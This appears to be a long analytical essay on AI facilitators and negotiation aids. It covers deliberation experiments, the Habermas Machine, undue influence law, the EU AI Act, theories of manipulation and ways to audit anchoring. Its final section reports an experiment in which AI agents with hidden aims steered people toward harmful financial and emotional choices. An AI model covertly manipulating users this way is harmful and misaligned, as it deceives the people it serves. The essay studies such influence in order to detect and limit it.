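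Perhaps the questions mattered more than the summaries. People who have to give reasons may find it easier to defend feeding children than funding organisations whose work they can't picture. In a group without a facilitator, one participant called the women's charity "too vague". This is also speculation, but it would explain why the principles facilitator had the larger effect.

The researchers also report that Gemini increased donations to an animal charity in the first experiment. This evidence is weaker because every group in that experiment had a facilitator, so the comparison with unassisted groups wasn't randomised. Neither experiment included a human facilitator, who might have repeated the same figures.

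To test whether summaries create anchors, researchers could randomly vary what the facilitator repeats. It might restate every proposed split in some groups, only the most unusual one in others, and only people's reasons in the rest. If summaries do create anchors, final splits should move towards the figures the facilitator repeats. Researchers should also predict the drop for the women's charity in advance and treat each group as one observation. The existing data include everyone's private split before the discussion, so they could provide a first check. Groups with a summarising facilitator should end up closer to their most unusual member's starting point than groups without one.

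### Feeling included

Participants who preferred a facilitator often said that it made sure everyone was heard. This was the second most common reason for preferring either style, after structure for the summarising facilitator and good questions for the principles one. But in their ratings after each round, participants reported feeling no more heard with a facilitator than without one, and messages were no more evenly divided among them. The summarising facilitator also wrote more than all three participants combined, and in the first experiment GPT-5 mini wrote almost six times as much as its groups did.

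Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too harsh, because counting messages doesn't measure influence. A quiet person who writes two messages may have more say than before if the facilitator repeats them accurately. A more informative measure would be how much each person's initial split affected the group's final split.

The size of the preference for facilitators is also uncertain. Parisi and colleagues report that it was highly significant, but two of the three rounds had a facilitator, so people choosing at random would prefer one of those rounds two-thirds of the time. Among people who preferred no facilitator, 239 comments mentioned how well the group already agreed. If each comment came from a different person, at least 35% of participants preferred no facilitator and at most 65% preferred one of the two facilitators. The researchers also say people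 trusted the process more with a facilitator, but their published survey has no question about trust.

### When there is a right answer

Nobody can say whether giving less to the women's charity made the decision better or worse. Other experiments avoid this problem by giving groups a question with a correct answer and dividing the clues among the members. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) asked 1,475 people in 281 groups to choose the best city for a sporting event. GPT-4o encouraged people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decision.

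*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with GPT-5. In the experiment, 138 groups of three chose between candidates for an academic job. GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early agreement, without knowing who the best candidate was. The share of groups that chose correctly rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

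A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from winning over a lone dissenter. When GPT-5 messaged each member privately, groups succeeded just as often as when it addressed everyone, even though they didn't share significantly more of the private information about the best candidate than unassisted groups. Encouraging agreement can help a group that is on the right track, but it could hurt a group whose lone dissenter is right.

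Two Google DeepMind studies from October 2026 report little overall change in people's opinions. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, 894 people discussed motions with an AI facilitator, and their views moved towards the motions by an average of 0.15 on a five-point scale. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* found that AI-guided reflection improved discussions without changing opinions disproportionately, but warns that even a carefully designed "neutral" AI could steer people unintentionally. A small average can hide larger shifts in opposite directions on different questions, so researchers need to report the results for each question.

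### A machine that drafts the group's opinion

In the Habermas Machine, an earlier Google DeepMind system, the AI writes the statement that the group is meant to endorse. The system takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

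1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold simulated elections.
3. The members ranked the winning drafts themselves.
4. They privately criticised their top choice, and the system produced revised drafts for them to rank.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that each simulated election chose one of 16 drafts and that members ranked the four winners. Members therefore saw only four of the 64 drafts, and the model's guesses about their preferences eliminated the other 60.

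The voting rule also affects which statement wins. Suppose three members prefer statement A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A. The machine uses the Schulze method, which chooses a statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. A wins, although two of the five members like it least. Another rule that also counts everyone equally gives two points for each first place and one for each second. Under that rule, B would win by seven points to six.

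Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this issue in a response to the study. mattdpearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their warning that different procedures can produce "very different collective choices from the same inputs". According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they also argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand these design choices and see it as objective.

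### Opinions that moved together

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, not professionals. Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly different in summarising opinions fairly or including the minority view.

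Tessler and colleagues found that groups also became less divided after the discussions. The larger side's lead over the smaller side grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so having a good joint statement may matter more than whether a machine writes it.

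The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

Tessler and colleagues argue that bias in the AI didn't cause these shifts, because groups whose statements leaned towards one side didn't move significantly further in that direction. But their estimate of this effect was positive (0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.25) and too imprecise to rule out steering. The assembly also had no comparison groups that discussed the same questions without the machine, so it can't show how much the machine contributed to the shifts.

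### Minority views in the text and in the group

The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched the average minority's 29% share of its group. After the criticism stage, the weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues calculated these weights by having software place each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement. The software's scores for people's written opinions correlated at only 0.64 with those people's own ratings, so the weights are approximate.

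People's opinions tended to move toward the majority view. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with disagreement, while minorities grew in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore have more than its share of influence on the group's statement and still lose supporters. This may be ordinary persuasion, but a fair-looking statement isn't enough to tell whether a process is neutral.

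In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the system is fair only if it predicts everyone's preferences equally well. Its predictions might be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, for example. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

An ordinary chatbot may not represent minority opinions as well as the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models summarized 3,000 opinions about ten questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the results. Unlike the Habermas Machine, these models didn't have participants' votes and criticisms to correct their summaries.

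Some critics object to the goal of consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related argument by the philosopher Alessandro Volpe, who notes that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. These objections have less force when people need an agreed text, such as a contract, than when they are debating politics. But unequal stakes matter more in a contract. The title of a letter by Spang and Coeckelbergh, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, suggests that giving everyone an equal vote may be unfair if the decision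 affects some people much more than others.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up project that removes people from most of the discussion. On a public website, AI agents interview their users, then write opinions and rank statements for them. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, and the people interviewed may have differed from other users. Still, in one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words. If agents replace unusual views with standard ones before the vote, even a perfectly fair voting rule can't recover the unusual views.

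## When influence over an agreement becomes undue

An AI facilitator that draws money away from one charity has influenced a decision, but it isn't obvious that anybody has done anything wrong. Judges, regulators, mediators and philosophers have tests for when influence goes too far, and these tests can give different results for the same negotiation aid. A court looks mainly at the people involved and the deal they made, while a theory of manipulation concerns the method of persuasion.

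### Trust and pressure in English law

In contract law, undue influence is a ground for setting an agreement aside. English judges recognise two forms. Actual undue influence involves improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. Presumed undue influence arises when one person trusts or depends on another, who may then take advantage without making a threat.

In *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given her property to its superior. The sisterhood's rules barred members from seeking outside advice without permission. After leaving, she sued to recover what remained of her gift. The Court of Appeal judges thought she could have reclaimed it earlier even though nobody had bullied her, but a majority held that she had waited too long. Lord Justice Lindley explained that if a gift is too large to be explained by friendship,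 charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient has to justify it.

The modern test comes from the House of Lords decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which concerned wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' business debts. Someone who relies on the presumption of undue influence must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other side then has to produce evidence that she acted freely. In a few relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, she doesn't have to prove the trust. The deal doesn't have to be a bad one, but Lord Nicholls observed that the issue seldom arises over a harmless one.

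Independent advice is evidence that a person chose freely, but it isn't proof, because someone can fully understand a transaction and still be under another person's influence. A person can also want to make a gift and know too little about it. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), a retired teacher gave £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who had looked after him. The trial judge found that he intended the gift, but the neighbour had never told him the total or discussed the resulting tax bill of almost £50,000. The England and Wales Court of Appeal set the gift aside because she couldn't show that he had made it after "full, free and informed thought".

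It is unclear whether undue influence requires wrongdoing. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls described it as the misuse of influence, whereas *Hammond* quotes an older view that courts step in for reasons of public policy, whether or not the recipient did anything wrong. In *Liability of third party volunteers*, Ridge (2023) cites a similar debate among scholars about whether the doctrine targets impaired consent or exploitation, and sides with Rick Bigwood, who emphasises exploitation. If impaired consent is enough, it doesn't matter that a chatbot has no motives, but if the doctrine requires exploitation, the claimant has to find a person or company that took advantage of her.

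### Overpersuasion in American law

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, defines undue influence in section 177 as unfair persuasion. The victim must either be under the persuader's domination or have a relationship with him that justifies her assuming he won't act against her welfare. Maine's highest court adopted this definition, according to LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller*.

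Pressure can be enough even without a relationship of trust. In the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a schoolteacher had just been through an arrest and 40 hours without sleep when his superintendent and principal came to his apartment. According to his complaint, they told him to resign immediately, said there was no time to see a lawyer, and threatened to dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he refused. The court held that these facts, if he could prove them, might justify cancelling his resignation. It listed seven common signs of excessive persuasion:

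- discussing the deal at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting on finishing at once
- stressing the terrible consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- leaving that person without advisers
- saying there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser

The court also cited a case in which a woman lying in hospital in a cast signed away her injury claims for a relatively small sum after an agent had spent two hours persuading her. An app could reproduce several of the seven signs by messaging an injured claimant at midnight with an offer that expires in ten minutes. But the victim also has to be unusually susceptible or the pressure unusually strong, so someone who buys a dress on impulse can't undo the purchase in court just because the saleswoman "used all her wiles".

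### Whose influence, and whose deal?

Both versions of the doctrine fit AI aids badly. A user may trust a chatbot completely, but she can't sue it, so she would have to show that she had placed her trust in the company behind it. She might succeed, because the House of Lords cared more about the degree of trust than about the type of relationship. But the judges also noted that banks don't normally have a relationship of trust of this kind with their customers, and subscribing to a chatbot seems closer to opening a bank account than to hiring a solicitor. Someone who has confided in a chatbot throughout her divorce has a better argument than someone who asked it for one figure.

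The company usually has no stake in the deal either. That need not defeat the claim, because the person exerting the influence doesn't have to gain from it, according to Page's *Sec 445 By Whom Undue Influence May Be Exerted*. The harder problem is that the contract is between two other people.

Suppose a chatbot badly misleads a tenant, who then settles with a landlord who knows nothing about it. Under Section 177, as under the duress rule in Open Casebook's *Defenses*, the settlement stands if the landlord acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the influence, and either gave something of value or relied on the deal. A promise can count as value, so most settlements would meet the last condition. This protects an innocent landlord but leaves the tenant to seek compensation from the chatbot's maker.

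The duress rule doesn't protect a party who is legally responsible for the person applying the pressure. A landlord who chose and paid for the software would therefore be easier to challenge, particularly if it acted as his agent. An insurer that had seen thousands of claimants accept the same misleading figure might also be easier to challenge, because it would have had reason to know it was misleading. Hidden claim valuations such as those from Colossus raise a different problem, since they influence the insurer's staff and not the claimant.

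English law sometimes expects an innocent party to take precautions. Whenever someone offers to guarantee a partner's debts for non-commercial reasons, the bank must make sure that the guarantor understands the risk, usually by getting confirmation from a solicitor. It doesn't have to investigate the relationship. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025) applied this rule to a joint mortgage of £384,000 because £39,500 of it was to pay off debts that only one partner owed. A platform could adopt a similar safeguard for large settlements, but the rule doesn't extend to ordinary commercial disputes.

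Small losses spread over many users, such as when a chatbot recommends slightly lower salaries to women, are also likely to fall outside both laws, because each agreement may look too ordinary to call for an explanation.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to the AI system itself, so it avoids some of these problems. It has been in effect since 2 February 2025. A breach requires all of the following, as Germany's regulator explains in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*:

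1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This leads someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
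5. The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

An undisclosed settlement formula doesn't automatically meet the second condition. A figure on a screen isn't subliminal, even if people don't realise how strongly it anchors them. A site that invents "similar cases" to make a low figure believable would be much more clearly deceptive. The fourth condition is hard to prove from a single negotiation, because nobody knows what the person would have agreed to without the software.

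Few individual purchase disputes would involve significant harm, but the article also mentions harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that many small losses add up. The operator doesn't have to intend the harm. But under *Recital 29*, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law aren't harmful manipulation in themselves, which leaves considerable room for argument about ordinary sales tactics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that manipulation through personal data or online platforms may also break other EU laws.

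The Act also classifies some AI used in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court) as high-risk. Annex III covers systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and those used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61 limits the latter to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. Software that helps an arbitrator apply contract law is a clear example. A chatbot that privately advises one side probably isn't covered, even though it may influence the settlement just as much.

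High-risk systems will need risk management, documentation and human oversight from 2 December 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They also prohibit AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026 according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2026, therefore, the ban on harmful manipulation applies to negotiation aids, but the high-risk duties do not yet.

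### What mediators owe the parties

Professional standards for mediators are stricter than contract law. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, put self-determination first. Each party should make free and informed choices about the process and the outcome, and may withdraw at any stage. Mediators must not undermine these choices to achieve a higher settlement rate. They may accept unequal payments from the parties only if this doesn't affect their impartiality, and they should not tie their fee to the result.

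A mediator may still suggest a figure. *User Protections in Online Dispute Resolution* (Van Arsdale, 2016) distinguishes facilitative mediators, who manage the discussion without advising on its substance, from evaluative ones, who may predict a court's decision or say what settlement they consider reasonable. Some platforms also offer standard terms as a starting point. Software that proposes an amount is therefore closest to an evaluative mediator, and its users need to know how reliable its evaluation is.

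The main standards for online dispute resolution come from the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution and the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution, which revised them in 2022. Under these standards, providers should be impartial, explain the risks and costs of taking part, and have humans oversee how much control AI has. The standards are voluntary unless a court, regulator or contract makes them binding. Someone who settles on a site that ignores them can't cancel the agreement for that reason alone.

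### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers and legal scholars have tried to define manipulative influence, whether or not it breaks a rule. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Suppose a site learns that a user gives in when she is tired, so it secretly holds back its low offers until midnight. She can't allow for the tactic because she doesn't know about it.

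Critics object that people also manipulate each other openly. A carpenter might say that his children will go hungry unless the client pays in full, and she may know what he is doing and still feel too guilty to refuse. Defenders of the account can reply that she knows about the pressure and can decide whether to resist it, so the carpenter has wronged her in some way other than manipulation. It is reasonable to reserve the word "manipulation" for hidden influence, but a test for hidden influence can't identify every kind of improper influence.

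In *The Ethics of Influence*, Sunstein (2016) calls influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A preselected waiver among 40 lines of small print would probably count, because it relies on people not thinking about it. But "sufficiently" is vague, and almost any way of presenting a choice affects people without their reflecting on it. For instance, some option has to come first on a menu. Sunstein accepts that manipulation is a matter of degree and that it isn't always wrong. On this view, a default that people can easily notice, understand and change need not be manipulative, even if most keep it.

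In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation by the influencer's aim, which is to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the influencer's own standards for what that person should believe, want or feel. A lawyer who frightens a claimant about a trial the lawyer knows is low-risk is manipulating the claimant, but an equally frightening warning about a real danger is not manipulation, because fear is the right response.

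This account seems to excuse too much when applied to software. A chatbot may convince an employee that her claim is worth three times its real value, though nobody at the company intended to mislead her. One reply is that this is a harmful mistake, which the company should correct and perhaps pay for, but it isn't manipulation. If the company finds the error and keeps it because users like the answer, its intentions become much harder to defend. The reply explains blame reasonably well, but it doesn't help the employee decide whether to trust the chatbot's estimate.

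### Should an AI intermediary owe its users loyalty?

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argues that some companies that hold people's data resemble doctors and lawyers, because their users depend on them and can't easily check what they do. As a remedy, he proposes treating these companies as information fiduciaries, with a legal duty to act for their users' benefit. They would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though less extensive ones than a doctor or lawyer owes.

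Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that these duties could conflict with directors' duties to a company and its shareholders, particularly under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. If a platform earns money by exploiting its users' attention, loyalty to them would threaten its profits. They also worry that the proposal would distract lawmakers from more fundamental reforms, such as limiting the market power of the largest platforms.

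In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Andrew Tuch responds to the claim that a company's duties to its users would be legally incompatible with its directors' duties to shareholders. Directors have to pursue shareholders' interests within the law, so if the law gave a company duties to its users, directors could not deliberately breach them to raise profits. Companies that manage other people's money already owe duties to clients while trying to make a profit for shareholders. This argument is convincing on legal compatibility but less reassuring about enforcement, because users would still have to discover that a company had quietly put its own interests first.

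Balkin's model is also harder to apply to a neutral mediator than to a one-sided adviser, because the mediator serves one person who wants a high price and another who wants a low one. It can keep both people's secrets and explain its proposal honestly to both, but it can't get the best possible price for each, so on price its loyalty can mean little more than impartiality.

### One repair dispute, five variations

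In an invented case, a homeowner in Britain has paid for a roof repair, but the roof still leaks. She expects to get £700 from going to court, after costs, and the roofer expects court to cost him £1,100. They use a website whose AI suggests a refund of £800, which would leave her £100 and him £300 better off than going to court.

In the original version, the site accurately explains that £800 is the average refund in similar disputes. The operator built the AI to predict typical refunds, and both people pay the same fee. She has spoken to an independent adviser, and either of them can refuse with one click. There is little reason to object under any of the tests.

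The following cases each change one fact, while the suggestion stays at £800 and everything else is disclosed. The table gives a rough judgement of how much reason each test provides for objecting. We assume that the operator offers the same service in Ireland so that we can include the AI Act.

| Test | Hidden basis | Roofer pays for the site | Tuned to maximise settlements | No other advice | £150 fee for refusing |
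|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undue influence in contract law | Some | None | None | Some | Some |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Little | None | Little | None | Little |
| Mediators' standards | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Strong |
| Hidden influence | Some | None | None | None | None |
| Bypassed reflection | Some | None | None | None | None |
| Faulty attitudes | None | None | None | None | None |
| Fiduciary loyalty | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong |

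Hiding the basis of the figure leaves the homeowner unable to judge how much weight it deserves. A mediator should object, because her choice is less informed. The test for hidden influence gives a less clear result, because she can see the figure, but the case for calling the influence hidden is stronger if the operator hides the basis so that she will rely on the anchor. Noggle's account gives no reason to object if the operator sincerely thinks £800 is a sensible figure. It would give one if the site called the figure her likely court award and the operator knew this was false.

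If the roofer pays the site and everyone knows it, nobody has deceived her, and the theories of manipulation don't apply. A fiduciary would still have a conflict of interest, and might need her informed consent to continue. The payment also matters in contract law, although it doesn't amount to undue influence. If the site did mislead her, the payment would make it harder for the roofer to claim that he was an innocent outsider.

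A site tuned to produce settlements could favour one side without anyone intending it. Suppose 95% of homeowners and 60% of roofers would accept a suggestion of £900, while 85% of homeowners and 80% of roofers would accept £800. If their decisions are independent, £900 produces a deal in 57% of cases and £800 in 68%. The AI suggests £800 because roofers are more likely to refuse. More people avoid court, but homeowners who would have accepted £900 receive £100 less. A mediator who presses for settlement to improve a success rate violates the Model Standards, though a suggestion the homeowner can freely refuse is a milder case. A duty of loyalty gives a stronger reason to object than the Model Standards do, because the operator has put its settlement rate ahead of what either user wants.

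Removing her independent adviser doesn't change what the site does, so the case comes out the same under the theories of manipulation. The change matters more in contract law, because the lack of advice makes it easier to argue that she depended on the site and is one of the signs of undue influence in *Odorizzi*. A mediator should also tell her that she may want advice before accepting.

The tests differ most on the fee. If refusing costs £150, going to court is worth only £550 to her, so even a £600 refund would leave her better off than refusing. She knows about the fee, understands it and can think it over, so none of the three accounts of manipulation gives a reason to object. But it penalises her for leaving, which conflicts with the mediator's duty to let parties withdraw freely. In court, she would probably do better to challenge the fee as an unfair consumer term than to claim undue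 influence, because a known charge isn't necessarily improper pressure.

Courts consider all the circumstances together, so the changes could matter more in combination. If the roofer paid for the site, and the site hid its reasoning, was her only source of advice and charged her for refusing, her case would be much stronger than if only one of those facts were true. He could still point out that £800 was more than she had expected to get from a court.

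## How to measure whether an aid steered an agreement

Suppose the homeowner and the roofer settle on an £800 refund after the site suggests £800. This doesn't show that the suggestion determined the refund, because they might have agreed on £800 without it. The suggestion's influence is the difference between what they agreed on and what they would have agreed on after seeing another figure or none. Nobody can observe that difference in a single dispute. But an operator can randomly assign different figures to disputes and compare the average refunds, because randomization makes the groups alike except for chance.

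The rates that operators usually publish can't replace this comparison. A site that perfectly predicted what people would have agreed on anyway could have an acceptance rate of 100% and no influence on the price. Another site could suggest £800 and have every user refuse, yet still raise the average refund from £700 to £730 because people bargained from its figure. Settlement rates don't measure the terms of the deals. Satisfaction doesn't measure them either, which is why the charity experiments measured outcomes and perceptions separately, and why Anthropic's survey of its office market couldn't establish who had got good prices.

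### Six measures of influence

The examples in this table are invented.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index | (Mean settlement with high figure − mean settlement with low figure) ÷ (high figure − low figure) | (£730 − £650) ÷ (£800 − £600) = 0.40 |
| Weight on advice | (Person's final figure − their first figure) ÷ (advice − their first figure) | (£880 − £1,000) ÷ (£800 − £1,000) = 0.60 |
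| Default effect | Share of deals with a term when it is preselected − share when it isn't | 70% − 25% = 45 points |
| Surplus shift | One side's mean share of the surplus with the suggestion − its mean share without it | 25% − 40% = −15 points |
| Awareness of influence | Average change people think the figure caused ÷ change it actually caused | £6 ÷ £30 = 0.20 |
| Willingness to reopen | Share who would reopen the deal after learning the figure's basis − share who would reopen it without learning this | 22% − 10% = 12 points |

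An anchoring index of 0 means that the figures made no difference, and 1 means that settlements moved as far as the figures did. The index comes from research on estimation. *What have I just done?* recounts an example in which people give a higher estimate of the length of the Mississippi if they are first asked whether it is longer than 2,000 miles than if they are asked about 70 miles. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman had a calibration group make estimates without an anchor, then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates so that the anchors for different questions were similarly extreme.

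Weight on advice suits a chatbot that gives everyone a different figure, but it requires each person to name a figure before seeing the chatbot's, which may make them stick to their own. The ratio also becomes erratic when the person's first figure is close to the advice. Someone who starts at £790, receives advice of £800 and ends at £770 has a weight on advice of −2.

To calculate the surplus shift, researchers need both reservation values:

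Homeowner's share = (refund − her reservation value) ÷ (roofer's reservation value − her reservation value)

With reservation values of £700 and £1,100, a refund of £800 gives her 25% of the surplus and £860 gives her 40%. Experimenters can assign these values, but in real disputes researchers have to ask people for them, and people may exaggerate if they suspect the site will use their answers. Researchers should also ask before the figure appears. If a misleading figure convinces her that she would get only £500 in court, a calculation based on her new reservation value would put her share at 50% for the same £800 refund.

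The last two measures also need a comparison group. People are poor judges of what influenced them, so their estimates are useful mainly when compared with the measured effect. Some people would reopen almost any deal, so the formula subtracts those who would do so without learning anything new.

### An audit of the roof-repair site

Suppose the site randomly shows £600, £800 or no figure in each new dispute, with both sides seeing the same screen. Refunds average £650 in the £600 group and £730 in the £800 group. The index is 0.40, so each extra pound in the suggestion raises the average refund by 40 pence.

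The group with no figure shows how much of that difference came from each figure. If its refunds average £700, the low figure lowered the average settlement by £50 and the high one raised it by £30. If they average £650, the low figure had no effect and the high one raised the average by the full £80. The index is 0.40 in both cases.

The third group can also serve as the calibration group. If its refunds average £700 with a standard deviation of £150 and follow a bell curve, £600 and £800 lie near the 25th and 75th percentiles. Jacowitz and Kahneman's percentiles would be about £545 and £855, so using £600 and £800 is a fairly gentle test. On the same curve, the average refunds of £650 and £730 are at about the 37th and 58th percentiles. Converting refunds into percentiles lets researchers combine results from roof repairs with results from disputes over much larger or smaller sums.

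An audit also needs enough disputes to separate an effect from chance. For a comparison of two groups, the usual formula is:

Settled disputes per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the audit would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. With a standard deviation of £150 and a difference of £40, the audit needs about 221 settled disputes per group. If 70% of disputes settle, the site needs 316 disputes per group, or 948 for all three.

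With 221 settlements in each group, the margin of error on the £80 difference is about £28 either way, so the index could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.54. Detecting a £10 difference would take about 3,500 settlements per group, so in practice only a large operator, or someone with access to its data, could do it. A £10 shift would still add up to £10 million across a million disputes.

The formula assumes that the settlements are independent. If one roofing firm is involved in 50 of the disputes, those settlements will resemble each other, and the firm's staff may notice that the figures vary. The site could put all of a firm's disputes in the same group, but it would then need more disputes.

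### When the figure changes who settles

Comparing only settled disputes can create an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose half of all disputes concern small leaks and would settle at £600, while the rest concern large ones and would settle at £800. An aid's suggestion of £800 changes none of these amounts, but it leads half the roofers in small-leak disputes to walk out. The average settlement then rises from £700 to about £733 because fewer small disputes are counted.

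| | £600 group | £800 group |
|---|---|---|
| Small leaks settled at £600, out of 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Large leaks settled at £800, out of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 75% |
| Average refund among settled disputes | £700 | £733 |

The index is 0.17, although nobody who settled got a different refund. Equal agreement rates wouldn't rule out the problem. If half of the homeowners with large leaks also walked away because of the £600 figure, both groups would have an agreement rate of 75%, and the false index would rise to 0.33.

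The safest remedy is to follow every dispute, including those that didn't settle, and compare what each side ended up with after a fixed period, whether from a settlement or from court, minus costs. This keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. It measures the figure's combined effect on the price and on whether people settle, which is slightly different from its effect on price alone but is arguably what the homeowner cares about.

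Researchers who have only the settled amounts can calculate a range for the figure's effect. Suppose 80% of disputes settle in the £600 group and 72% in the £800 group. The £800 figure would then have prevented one in ten of the £600 group's deals, but nobody knows which ones. Removing the lowest tenth of that group's refunds raises its average from £650 to about £679, and removing the highest tenth lowers it to about £621. The £800 figure therefore raised refunds by £51 to £109, and the index is between 0.25 and 0.55. This method assumes that the £800 figure never produced a deal that the £600 figure would have prevented, which is doubtful here because some homeowners would walk away from £600.

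### Influence that may be undue

A high index isn't evidence of anything improper. If £800 accurately estimates what a court would award, seeing the figure may just have corrected a homeowner's mistake. Four other measures are more relevant to the legal and ethical tests for undue influence, though none is enough to determine whether an agreement passes them.

The loss against informed preferences is the value to a person of the deal she would have made with full information, minus the value of the deal she made. The site could estimate this by giving a random group the £800 figure along with its basis, its usual error and a session with an independent adviser. If homeowners in that group get £760 on average and those who saw only the figure get £730, the uninformed homeowners lose £30 on average. The roofers they settled with gain the same amount, so an average across both sides would be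 zero and hide the loss.

Concealment is the figure's effect when people don't know how it was chosen, minus its effect when they do. If an £800 figure raises refunds by £30 when the site doesn't explain it, but by only £10 when the site discloses that it chose the figure to maximise settlements, concealment accounts for £20 of the £30 increase.

The effect of the cost of refusal is the acceptance rate when refusing is costly minus the rate when it is free. An operator that already charges people £150 for refusing can measure this by waiving the fee for a random group. If 80% accept with the fee and 62% accept without it, then in every 100 disputes about 18 of the 80 acceptances depend on the fee and not on the merits of the offer.

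Tilt towards the payer is the easiest to check, because the test needs no human participants. An auditor can submit the same case files twice and change only who pays the site. If the suggested refund averages £830 when homeowners pay and £790 when roofers pay, the tilt is £40. With an anchoring index of 0.40, that would shift the average settlement by about £16.

### How recent experiments measured manipulation

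Researchers who study AI manipulation also have to decide what counts as harm. The following experiments had no second party who could refuse or bargain, so they show how AI can change one person's beliefs or choices, but not what two people would have agreed on.

One approach is to decide in advance which choices are harmful. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people invented scenarios about purchases or emotional problems, each with one best option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. In the financial scenarios, they switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the agent had a hidden aim, compared with 28.3% when it tried to help. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a gap of about 27 points rather than 33.) The rate was similar, at 59.6%, when the agent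 with the hidden aim also had a list of psychological tactics. Without the helpful agent as a comparison, the researchers might have blamed manipulation for every harmful switch. Satisfaction would also have been a misleading measure, because 86.8% of people in the financial scenarios found the agent with the hidden aim helpful.

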